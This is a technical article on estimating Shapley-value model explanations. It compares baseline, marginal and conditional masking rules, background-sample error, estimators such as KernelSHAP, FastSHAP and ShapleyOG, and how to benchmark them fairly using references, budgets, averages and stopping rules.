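The baseline rule is a family of rules, one for each choice of baseline. Ren and colleagues give an example equivalent to f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4). With baselines of 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of 1 for both, x₁ gets −1 and x₂ gets 0.

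### Error from the background sample

The marginal rule defines v(S) as an average over a whole population, but a program averages over a finite set of background rows. Each computed v(S) is therefore also an estimate, and evaluating one coalition with B rows takes B runs of the model.

In the two-feature example, marginal Shapley values computed from B random background rows have an expected squared error of 2.125/B, even though all four coalitions are evaluated. For 100 rows, the expected error is 0.021, or 0.019 after normalising. In a larger game, evaluating more coalitions can't reduce this error unless each evaluation draws new background rows.

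One hundred rows is a common choice. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) quotes a description of the SHAP software library, in which some explainers, including the exact one, pick 100 rows at random from any larger background set. In the two-feature example, two "exact" results computed from different sets of 100 rows would have an expected squared distance of 0.0425. This difference does not affect a comparison if the reference and the estimates use the same rows, since those rows then define the game.

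Baniecki and colleagues reduce the error by choosing the rows more carefully. Their method uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small subset whose averages match those of the full dataset for a whole class of smooth functions. The largest mismatch over the class is the maximum mean discrepancy. They prove that the error in any v(S) is at most a version of this discrepancy times the model's largest absolute output. (The proof replaces the integral of f² with the square of that output, which is valid only if the features range over a region of volume at most 1, as they do when scaled to between 0 and 1.)

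In their experiments, they used the explanation computed with the full validation set as background as the ground truth. These sets had between 1,000 and 25,000 rows, and they cut the largest to 20 times the size of the compressed set. They ran each reference three times and averaged the results because some explainers are random. The methods under test used roughly the square root of the number of rows, for instance 32 out of 1,000.

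On four tabular datasets, selecting rows by thinning instead of at random lowered mean absolute error by 38% to 40% for KernelSHAP and by 27% to 45% for permutation sampling. Across the wider set of experiments, random selection often needed two to three times as many rows to reach the same error. Clustering the data often led to higher errors. The SHAP documentation recommends clustering for large background sets, but with a different algorithm from the one tested in these experiments.

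This reference has sampling error because it averages only thirty permutations, from three runs of the permutation explainer at its default of ten. Error from sampling coalitions affects both thinned and random rows, so the reduction in background error alone is probably larger than the reported percentages. The reference also follows the marginal rule, so a better background set brings the estimates closer to the marginal values but not to the conditional ones.

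### Estimating the conditional values

The two rules are easy to confuse, as happened with KernelSHAP. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, split the method into a regression on sampled coalitions and a procedure for estimating v(S). Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, but their procedure treats the features as independent, so it effectively uses the marginal rule. Sampling more coalitions improves only the regression. Aas and colleagues keep the regression and replace the estimate of v(S) with one that accounts for dependence between features.

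The effect of the second part is hard to measure on real data because the true conditional distribution is unknown. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated eight normally distributed features in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. The correlation between features i and j was ρ^|i−j|, with ρ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted linear models and models with cosine terms, with up to four pairwise interactions, to 1,000 training rows and explained 250 new inputs.

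With normal data, the distribution of the absent features given the present ones has a formula, so Olsen and colleagues could estimate the true v(S) by sampling from it directly. They suggest 10,000 samples per coalition, while the competing sampling methods used 250, so a method that drew from the correct distribution would have 40 times the reference's variance. Eight features have only 254 coalitions besides ∅ and N, and every method used them all. All the error therefore comes from v(S) and none from choosing coalitions, which is the reverse of most estimator benchmarks.

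The methods fell into two groups. One group draws values for the absent features and averages the model's output, either from an assumed distribution, from a learned generative model or, as in the marginal rule, from random training rows. The other trains a regression to predict the model's output from the present features alone. The main results were:

- With independent features, the marginal rule was among the most accurate methods.
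- With correlated features, methods that assumed a normal distribution usually won, as one would expect with normal data. The marginal rule was often the worst at high correlation.
- In the simplest linear setup, separate linear regressions for each coalition did best, but they did poorly once the model contained interactions.
- At ρ = 0.9, a flexible regression called projection pursuit overtook the generative models in the more complex setups.

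The regressions were also much faster once trained. In one setup, sampling from the normal distribution took 37 minutes of processor time for 250 explanations. Projection pursuit regression took 100 seconds to train and then half a second to produce all 250.

A weaker check works on real data. The conditional expectation predicts the model's output from the features in S with the smallest possible mean squared error, so a researcher can test which estimate of v(S) best predicts that output on new inputs. This ranks the estimates but doesn't show how far the best one is from the true v(S). Errors in v(S) can also cancel out in the Shapley values, so the estimates may rank somewhat differently when judged by the accuracy of their Shapley values.

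### Two kinds of error in the game itself

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, take the conditional values as the target and split the error of any other method into two parts. Let v̂ be a method's value function estimated from a finite dataset, and v̂_∞ the function it would reach with unlimited data. Then

φ(v̂) − φ(v) = [φ(v̂) − φ(v̂_∞)] + [φ(v̂_∞) − φ(v)]

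where v is the conditional game. They call the first bracket observation bias and the second structural bias. Observation bias includes what statisticians would call variance, since it depends on which rows happen to be in the dataset. The formula assumes exact Shapley values for each game, so an estimator that samples coalitions adds a third error.

For the marginal rule with 100 background rows, the two-feature example has an expected squared observation bias of 0.021 and a squared structural bias of 1.125. Using ten times as many rows would reduce the total by less than 2%.

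Reducing either bias tends to increase the other. A fixed baseline needs no data, so it has no observation bias, but its structural bias can be large. Averaging only over rows that match the present features exactly removes structural bias but can fail badly on rare values. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model is f = 10x₂, the features are independent, and the input is (5, 1). If this input is the only one of 100 rows with x₁ = 5, exact matching makes it look as if knowing x₁ = 5 raises the prediction from about 0 to 10. Feature 1 then gets a Shapley value of about 5 instead of 0.

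The same trade-off can explain a result of Olsen and colleagues. With only 100 training rows, the marginal rule did better relative to the other methods, and with 5,000 or more it did worse. More data helps a method that has to learn how the features depend on one another, but it doesn't reduce the marginal rule's structural bias.

Zhao and colleagues measured observation bias for XGBoost models on bike rental and census data. Under the marginal rule, the bias levelled off at about 1,000 rows. With a neural network trained to estimate the conditional values, the bias on the census data was still much higher at 10,000 rows. Because the values for unlimited data are unknown, they used each method's own result on the full training set as its reference (15,379 rows for bike rentals and 32,561 for the census). If the smaller sets were drawn from these rows, they shared data with the reference,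 which lowers the measured bias. For a plain average, using 10,000 of the 15,379 rows would make the measured variance about 65% too low.

### DeepSHAP and FastSHAP as compared methods

Papers often compare fast methods for neural networks with methods that perturb the input, such as KernelSHAP, which raises the question of whether both use the same rule for missing features. DeepSHAP, one of the fast methods, passes the difference between the input and one or more background inputs backwards through the network. According to Chen and colleagues, the existing methods designed for deep networks are biased even as estimates of the marginal Shapley values, and none of them estimates the conditional values. The gap between DeepSHAP and a conditional reference would therefore include both DeepSHAP's error in approximating the marginal values and the difference between the marginal and conditional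 values.

Computing a reference for each rule separates approximation error from the difference in target. DeepSHAP's approximation error is its distance from Shapley values computed with its own background inputs, and the difference in target is the distance between the two references. The squares of these distances don't simply add up to DeepSHAP's squared error against the other reference. In the two-feature example, the estimates (0.85, 0.65) and (0.65, 0.85) both have a squared error of 0.02 against the marginal values, but their squared errors against the conditional values are 0.845 and 1.445.

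Some gradient-based methods also divide the credit differently. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each component by that feature's change. For f = x₁·x₂² at (2, 1) and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are (1, 1), but integrated gradients gives (2/3, 4/3), so the two can disagree even with the same baseline. Baniecki and colleagues test expected gradients, a version that averages over background rows, and avoid this problem by using the same method with many more rows as the reference.

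*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to predict all the Shapley values for an input in a single pass. Training minimises the KernelSHAP regression loss over many inputs, so it needs no Shapley values as labels. The default rule for missing features is conditional. A second network learns to predict the original model's output from partly masked inputs, and with ideal training its predictions would equal the conditional expectation of that output given the unmasked features.

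In the tests on tabular data, FastSHAP, the competing estimators and the reference, which is KernelSHAP run to convergence, all use the same value function. On a bank marketing dataset with 17 features, the competitors needed at least 200 evaluations, and sometimes nearly 1,000, to match FastSHAP's accuracy under each of the conditional, marginal and baseline rules. FastSHAP's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the rule. Under the conditional rule, however, the estimates and the reference rely on the same masked-input network, so the comparison can't measure how far that network is from the true conditional expectation.

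The image experiments do mix rules. Jethani and colleagues considered reference Shapley values infeasible for images, so they measured how quickly classification accuracy changed as they removed or added the most important regions first. A good explanation should have a low area under the curve for removal (exclusion) and a high one for addition (inclusion):

| Method | Masking rule | CIFAR-10 exclusion / inclusion | Imagenette exclusion / inclusion |
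|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | Conditional | 0.42 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP-S | Conditional | 0.54 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | Baseline of zeros | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | Background inputs | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.74 |

KernelSHAP-S is KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's masked-input network, so the second and third rows differ only in the rule. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP leads plain KernelSHAP by 0.22 on exclusion, but nearly half of that lead disappears when KernelSHAP uses the same rule. On inclusion, FastSHAP and plain KernelSHAP appear equally good, while KernelSHAP-S is 0.08 better than both.

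The measure may favour the conditional rule, because Jethani and colleagues scored partial images with another network trained in much the same way as the masked-input network. DeepSHAP's scores are close to those of KernelSHAP with zeros, so its gap to FastSHAP may be due as much to the rule as to the quality of its approximation. These scores also can't show which of the two methods that share the conditional rule is more accurate, since FastSHAP is better on exclusion and KernelSHAP-S on inclusion.

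### The model or the data

The rule a reference should follow depends on the purpose of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two features that record the same quantity in different units, so x₁ is always 2x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ give identical predictions on every real input. If both features average zero, the marginal values for the input (2, 1) are (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second. The conditional values are (10.5, 10.5) for both.

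People who want fidelity to the model can defend the marginal answer, because the two formulas react differently if one input is wrong. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed changes the first prediction by 1 and the second by 19, which matters to an engineer worried about a faulty sensor. The conditional rule can also assign nonzero values to features the model never uses. If the model in the earlier two-feature example returned x₁, the marginal values would be (2, 0) and the conditional values (1.75, 0.25). The conditional values would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether a lender's model uses a particular feature.

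The main argument for the conditional rule is that the other two evaluate the model on inputs that can't occur. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience. They trained a classifier to recognise unrealistic inputs, and it flagged 54% of the inputs the marginal rule produced on the bike data and 45% on the census data. For the baseline rule, the figures were 67% and 76%. A model's behaviour on such inputs has never been tested against real outcomes. A dishonest developer can also manipulate the explanation by changing the model's outputs for impossible inputs, without changing any real prediction.

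This argument is strongest when the aim is to learn about the world, for example to find risk factors for a disease. But the conditional rule has to be estimated, and the estimate can be unfaithful to the data. Zhao and colleagues added a column to the census data that repeated weekly working hours in minutes. The marginal and baseline rules gave all the credit to the original column. The network trained to estimate the conditional values gave each column some credit, but not the equal shares that columns with identical information should receive.

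Ren and colleagues doubt that an odd-looking baseline is necessarily bad. They consider a masking rule good if it removes the interactions that involve the absent features without creating new ones. They measured the strength of the remaining and new interactions relative to the original ones, so lower scores are better. On two image datasets, the conditional rule scored 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 1.17 and 0.66 for a baseline of zeros. Baselines that they trained with this criterion in mind scored 0.22 and 0.12. A fixed baseline can therefore beat the conditional rule by this criterion, although the training gave theirs an advantage.

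*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values generally fail as measures of feature importance because the game they are computed from doesn't match what people want from an explanation. The paper advises against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

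## Running a fair comparison and checking convergence

In a fair comparison, every estimator gets the same game, budget and reference, so that differences in measured error come from the estimators. The tests of ShapleyOG by Rundel and colleagues are a good example. They cover seven estimators and 15 games with 13 to 111 players, in enough detail to check how each choice affects the result.

ShapleyOG is a faster version of ShaplEIG, which models the unknown coalition values as correlated normal variables. The correlation between two coalitions is a product of factors between 0 and 1, one for each player who belongs to only one of them. If there are two such players, with factors 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.45. ShaplEIG learns the factors from the coalition values it has already evaluated. Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so they are also normally distributed under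 this model, and their means serve as the estimates. ShaplEIG next evaluates the coalition that is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values.

ShaplEIG normally relearns the factors after every evaluation. On a 101-player game built from crime data, 2,048 evaluations took 18 hours of extra computation. ShapleyOG models only the odd part of the game, evaluates complementary pairs, and relearns the factors only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. These changes and some faster algebra cut the extra computation from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across the 15 games, ShapleyOG's error ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 times ShaplEIG's, with a geometric mean of 1.03.

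### The game and the choice of cases

The first step is to fix the masking rule, the background rows and any randomness inside v. If a method uses a different masking rule from the reference, its error curve levels off at the distance between the two games' Shapley values.

The rule for absent features can differ between games. In most of the games used to explain the tabular network TabPFN, Rundel and colleagues mark absent features as missing. In the Forest Fires game, they remove those features from both the explained input and the examples that TabPFN learns from. Within a game, the same rule applies to every estimator, so the rankings remain fair.

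The games should differ in size and structure, but the need for exact reference values limits the choice. The ten games with up to 20 players explain neural networks, while the five with 64 to 111 players explain tree ensembles. ShapleyOG has an average rank of 1.0 on all five tree games at every budget, and other methods beat it only on the smaller games. Because size and model type change together, the results can't separate their effects.

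### The reference and its error

All the reference values in this test are exact. We can check them for noise with permutation sampling, because its squared error should halve whenever the budget doubles. On the crime data, its normalised squared error fell from 0.078 with 256 evaluations to 0.0021 with 8,192, a 37-fold drop for a 32-fold increase in budget, with no sign of levelling off.

If the reference had instead come from one permutation sampling run of 8,192 evaluations, its noise would add about 0.0021 to every measured error. ShapleyOG's true error at that budget is 0.000051 and OddSHAP's is 0.00015, so the measured difference between them would shrink from threefold to about 5%. Reducing the noise to a tenth of ShapleyOG's error would take roughly 3.4 million evaluations per explained input. A comparison that uses a high-sample reference should therefore report the reference's variance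 in the same units as the results and correct for it where possible.

Several faults leave a recognisable shape in the error curves when both axes are logarithmic:

| Shape of the curves | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All methods level off at the same height | Noise in the reference | Compare the height with the reference's variance |
| One method levels off and the others keep falling | Bias in that method, or a different masking rule | Compare the values of v for a few coalitions |
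| One curve bends downwards near the reference's budget | Samples shared with the reference | Recompute the reference with a new seed |
| Curves plunge as the budget approaches 2ⁿ | The budget covers most of the game | Use a larger game |

### Equal budgets

The budget has to include every evaluation, including warm-up phases and pilot samples. ShapleyOG starts with the empty and full coalitions, every single player and every coalition that lacks one player. With 111 players this takes 224 evaluations, so a budget of 256 leaves only 16 pairs for the algorithm to choose. Its error at that budget is 0.010, compared with 0.046 for OddSHAP. This lead probably comes more from the surrogate or the starting coalitions than from adaptive selection. The ShapleyOG ablation study can't separate these effects, because every version it tests selects coalitions adaptively.

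Pairs are easy to miscount because each one takes two evaluations. Covert and Lee report that paired sampling cut the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets. Their pseudocode counts a pair as one sample. If the comparison does the same, pairing cut the number of evaluations by a factor of only about 4.5.

Default settings can also make a comparison unfair. Rundel and colleagues ran the competing methods with the defaults of the shapiq library, which doesn't pair coalitions for KernelSHAP. With 1,024 evaluations on the crime data, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.034 and Leverage SHAP 0.0038. Leverage SHAP pairs coalitions and never repeats one, so the ninefold gap is weak evidence about which coalition sizes are best to sample. Thies and colleagues substantially lowered ProxySHAP's error by tuning its tree surrogate, so a tuned new method should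 be compared with older methods that have also been tuned.

Equal numbers of evaluations don't mean equal running times. If one evaluation costs c seconds, a run takes c·T seconds plus the estimator's own computation, or overhead. On a bankruptcy dataset with 64 features, ShapleyOG reaches an error of 0.000077 with 4,096 evaluations and 212 seconds of overhead. OddSHAP needs 8,192 evaluations to get to 0.000084. Leaving out OddSHAP's overhead, the times are:

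| Cost per evaluation | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 253 s | 82 s |
| 0.1 s | 622 s | 819 s |
| 1 s | 4,308 s | 8,192 s |

OddSHAP and ShapleyOG perform equally well when each evaluation takes about 0.05 seconds, or less if OddSHAP's overhead is included. Rundel and colleagues found the same pattern across games. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner, and at 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lowest error for the same total time.

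The relevant measure is the time per evaluation after batching. A network that takes 0.1 seconds for a batch of 100 inputs takes 0.001 seconds per evaluation, which favours OddSHAP. Adaptive methods normally can't use large batches because each choice depends on earlier results. In ShapleyOG, however, the observed values affect the choice only when the algorithm relearns its factors, so it could in principle evaluate all the pairs between two such updates at once.

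### Seeds and instances

Rundel and colleagues use 30 seeds per game, and each seed selects a different input to explain. This is a sensible way to measure average error, but one run per input isn't enough to separate random variation in sampling from differences between inputs.

Measuring bias takes many runs on the same input. Covert and Lee ran each estimator 100 times on each of 100 inputs from three datasets. For unbiased KernelSHAP without pairing, the measured squared bias on the three datasets was 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0026. In each case this was about 1% of the variance, the amount that random error alone would produce with 100 runs.

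### What each error metric rewards

An estimator that returns zero for every player has a normalised squared error of exactly 1, which gives the measure a natural scale. In the three-player game, dividing 13 equally among the players gives an error of 0.30 without any sampling. Such trivial answers are worth including in a comparison. With 256 evaluations on the crime data, SVARM had an error of 5.4, much worse than returning zeros.

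Rank correlation compares the order of the players, and top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest-scoring players an estimate gets right. These metrics can disagree even with three players, whose exact values are (8, 4, 1):

| Estimate | Normalised squared error | Rank correlation | Top player correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 8, 2) | 1.00 | 1.0 | Yes |
| (6, 7, 0) | 0.17 | 0.5 | No |
| (8, 2, 3) | 0.10 | 0.5 | Yes |

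Rank correlation suits a user who needs only the order, but it counts swaps among negligible players as well as important ones. Top-k overlap ignores the negligible players, but the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of players. Two random top-five lists share an average of 2.5 players in a ten-player game and 0.25 in a hundred-player game.

The area under the convergence curve combines the errors at several budgets into one number. On a linear scale, the small budgets tend to dominate because the errors are largest there. For the AdultCensus game, which has 14 players, ShapleyOG's area between 256 and 8,192 evaluations is less than half of OddSHAP's, but its error at 8,192 evaluations is more than twice OddSHAP's. A user with a fixed budget should look at the error at that budget.

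### How averaging changes the winner

These are some of the results for individual games, as geometric means of the normalised squared error over 30 inputs:

| Game (players) | Evaluations | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Fires (13) | 256 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| AdultCensus (14) | 256 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
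| AdultCensus (14) | 8,192 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Crime (101) | 256 | 7.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.061 |
| Crime (101) | 8,192 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Averaged over the 14 games that reach 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG's rank among the seven estimators is between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget, and OddSHAP's is between 2.0 and 2.6. ShapleyOG also has the lowest pooled geometric mean throughout. Within single games, the winner can depend on the type of average, as it does for a movie review classifier (IMDB) with 256 evaluations and an image classifier (DINOv2) with 512:

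| Game | Average | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Geometric mean | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| IMDB | Arithmetic mean | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| IMDB | Average rank | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| DINOv2 | Geometric mean | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| DINOv2 | Arithmetic mean | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| DINOv2 | Average rank | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

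ShapleyOG has the lowest geometric mean in both games but not the lowest arithmetic mean, because it has a few larger errors. The arithmetic mean is the better guide for someone who would be harmed by an occasional bad explanation.

The arithmetic mean across games can depend on a single hard game. At 256 evaluations, the average of the arithmetic means for all 15 games is 0.046 for Leverage SHAP and 0.049 for OddSHAP. Without the Forest Fires game, the averages are 0.041 and 0.031, which puts OddSHAP ahead.

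The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since one very easy game can inflate an estimator's lead. At 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG's error on the ResNet18 image classifier is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, about 125 times smaller than OddSHAP's, although both errors are negligible in practice. Removing this game reduces ShapleyOG's pooled lead over OddSHAP from a factor of about 2.5 to under 1.9. The geometric mean also doesn't work with the negative values that correcting for reference noise sometimes produces.

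Average ranks avoid both problems, but they ignore the size of the differences and depend on which methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B on six of ten inputs, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Now add two variants of B that always do slightly worse than B. On the four inputs where B wins, A drops from second to fourth place, which raises its average rank to 2.2, while B's stays at 1.6. B now appears better, although neither method's errors have changed.

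Whichever average is used, it needs a measure of uncertainty. Thies and colleagues report the standard error over 30 inputs per dataset. When every method explains the same inputs, it is more informative to take the difference in log error between methods on each input and report the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation caused by some inputs being harder for every method.

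A claim about new games has to be based on the number of games, not inputs, because inputs to the same model resemble one another. The pooled ranks come from 420 inputs but only 14 games. At 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG had the best average rank in nine of the 14. Rundel and colleagues don't know what distinguishes the games where it loses. The share of coalitions evaluated can't fully explain the difference, because the budget covers half of all coalitions both in AdultCensus, where ShapleyOG loses, and in the IMDB and ResNet18 games, where it wins.

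### Standard errors from a single run

A new prediction has no reference values to compare against, but an unbiased estimator's error can still be estimated from the run itself, because its mean squared error equals its variance. For permutation sampling, a player's standard error is the standard deviation of its sampled marginal contributions divided by √m, where m is the number of sampled orders. After 400 orders in the three-player game, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.40 for player 1 and ±0.14 for player 3.

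Each 95% interval is for a single player's Shapley value, so with 20 players, about one interval on average will miss the true value. By the union bound, widening the half-width from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors gives at least a 95% probability that all 20 intervals contain their true values.

The same applies to a reweighted correction if its surrogate was fitted on other coalitions. The user can also use a pilot sample, like the one Liu and colleagues use in EASE, to predict the error of other designs before spending the main budget.

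Covert and Lee estimate the variance of KernelSHAP's final estimate during the run by fitting separate batches of m coalitions and scaling down the variance between the batch estimates. If the final estimate uses T coalitions, its variance is about m/T times that of a batch estimate. Each batch must be large enough to determine a fit, and there must be a fair number of them, because with ten batches and normal errors, the standard deviation of the variance estimate is 47% of the true variance.

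Mayer and Wüthrich's formula for KernelSHAP's variance gives standard errors from a single fit by substituting the sample's residuals for the unknown ones. But these residuals are too small, because the regression was fitted to the same data. With 100 players and 200 evaluations, the average squared residual in an ordinary regression is about half as large as it should be. When coalitions are sampled in pairs, each pair also has to count as one draw. Treating the two coalitions as independent in the three-player game would give an expected squared error of 87/T instead of 3/T.

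ShapleyOG also reports a standard deviation for each Shapley value. This is calculated from assumed correlations between coalitions, so it can be too small if those assumptions are wrong for the game.

### When to stop

Covert and Lee turn standard errors into a stopping rule. Sampling ends when the largest standard error is below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates:

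maxᵢ σᵢ/√T < t · (maxᵢ φ̂ᵢ − minᵢ φ̂ᵢ)

where σᵢ/√T is player i's standard error after T samples. They suggest t = 0.01 as an example. Solving for T gives a forecast of the number of samples needed:

T ≈ [ maxᵢ σᵢ / (t · (maxᵢ φ̂ᵢ − minᵢ φ̂ᵢ)) ]²

With permutation sampling in the three-player game, the largest σᵢ is √17 and the gap is 8 − 1 = 7. The forecast is 17/0.07² ≈ 3,470 orders, and halving t would quadruple it. When sampling stops, the expected normalised squared error is about 0.00013.

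They compared the forecast with the number of samples actually needed in 250 runs, using a threshold of 0.005 for the census data. Early forecasts tended to be too high, probably in part because the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard deviations, but they became more accurate as samples accumulated.

The rule works poorly when the true gap is zero or when one large player determines it. If all players have the same Shapley value but variable marginal contributions, the measured gap is only noise and shrinks as fast as the standard errors, so sampling may never stop. If one player is worth 10 and the rest about 0.05 each, sampling stops at a standard error of about 0.1, when the estimated order of the small players is still mostly random. Checking after every sample also makes the run likely to end when the estimated standard error happens to be too low. Checking only at budgets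 fixed in advance, such as successive doublings, reduces that risk.

### Why agreement between runs can't reveal a shared bias

Repeating the whole run is the simplest check, and it works for any estimator. If the estimator has bias b and two runs have random errors e₁ and e₂, the estimates are φ + b + e₁ and φ + b + e₂, and their difference is e₁ − e₂. The bias cancels, so even close agreement between the runs gives information only about the variance. Half of their expected squared distance equals the variance of one run.

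Comparing two different estimators is more informative. Their expected squared distance is the sum of the two variances plus the squared distance between their biases. In the earlier truncation example, two truncated runs of 10,000 orders nearly agree, but the expected squared distance between a truncated and an untruncated run is 1.007, which reveals the bias.

Summing the estimates is another check, and it takes almost no extra computation. Exact Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is 13 here, but the truncated estimates converge to values that add up to 12. KernelSHAP would pass this check even with a badly biased fit, because its regression constrains the estimates to add up to the correct total.

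Neither check detects an error in the game v. Two estimators that use the same 100 background rows, or the same stored noisy values, can agree perfectly on the Shapley values of the wrong game. Recomputing v with new rows or new random seeds shows how much the Shapley values depend on them.

### Faithfulness scores when no reference exists

For some large games, researchers can neither compute exact reference values nor run enough samples to estimate them well, so they score explanations by how well they describe the model. Thies and colleagues did this for the image-text network CLIP, explaining 200 image-caption pairs with between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls.

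The main score is the area between the insertion and deletion curves, where larger is better. These curves resemble the inclusion and exclusion curves in the FastSHAP tests but track the model's output instead of its accuracy. ProxySHAP offered a better trade-off between this area and the computation required than ProxySPEX and the regression method originally used for the task. Adding the residual correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long and didn't improve the score.

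For single-player scores, these curves depend only on how the scores rank the players. The estimates (8, 4, 1), (16, 8, 2) and (4.4, 4.3, 4.2) all produce the same curves, although only the first is correct. The result for the residual correction therefore doesn't show that the correction left the estimation error unchanged.

Thies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with R² faithfulness, the share of the variation in v across test coalitions that the estimated scores predict. This measure uses the sizes of the scores, but it can still be higher for wrong Shapley values than for exact ones. Suppose the prediction for a coalition in the three-player game is the sum of its members' scores, and all eight coalitions count equally. The exact values (8, 4, 1) then have an R² of 0.52. Subtracting 1.375 from each raises it to 0.77, although player 3's score becomes negative. Shapley values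 are the best additive fit only under the KernelSHAP weights and with the values of ∅ and N matched exactly.

R² comes closer to measuring estimation error in the CLIP test, because the target there was the faithful Banzhaf interaction index rather than a Shapley value. This index is defined as the best fit to the game when all coalitions count equally. If the test coalitions are a large uniform sample, any departure from the exact index lowers R² by an amount that depends on a weighted squared error of the scores. R² can then rank estimators correctly, but it can't give the size of their errors because the R² of the exact index is unknown.
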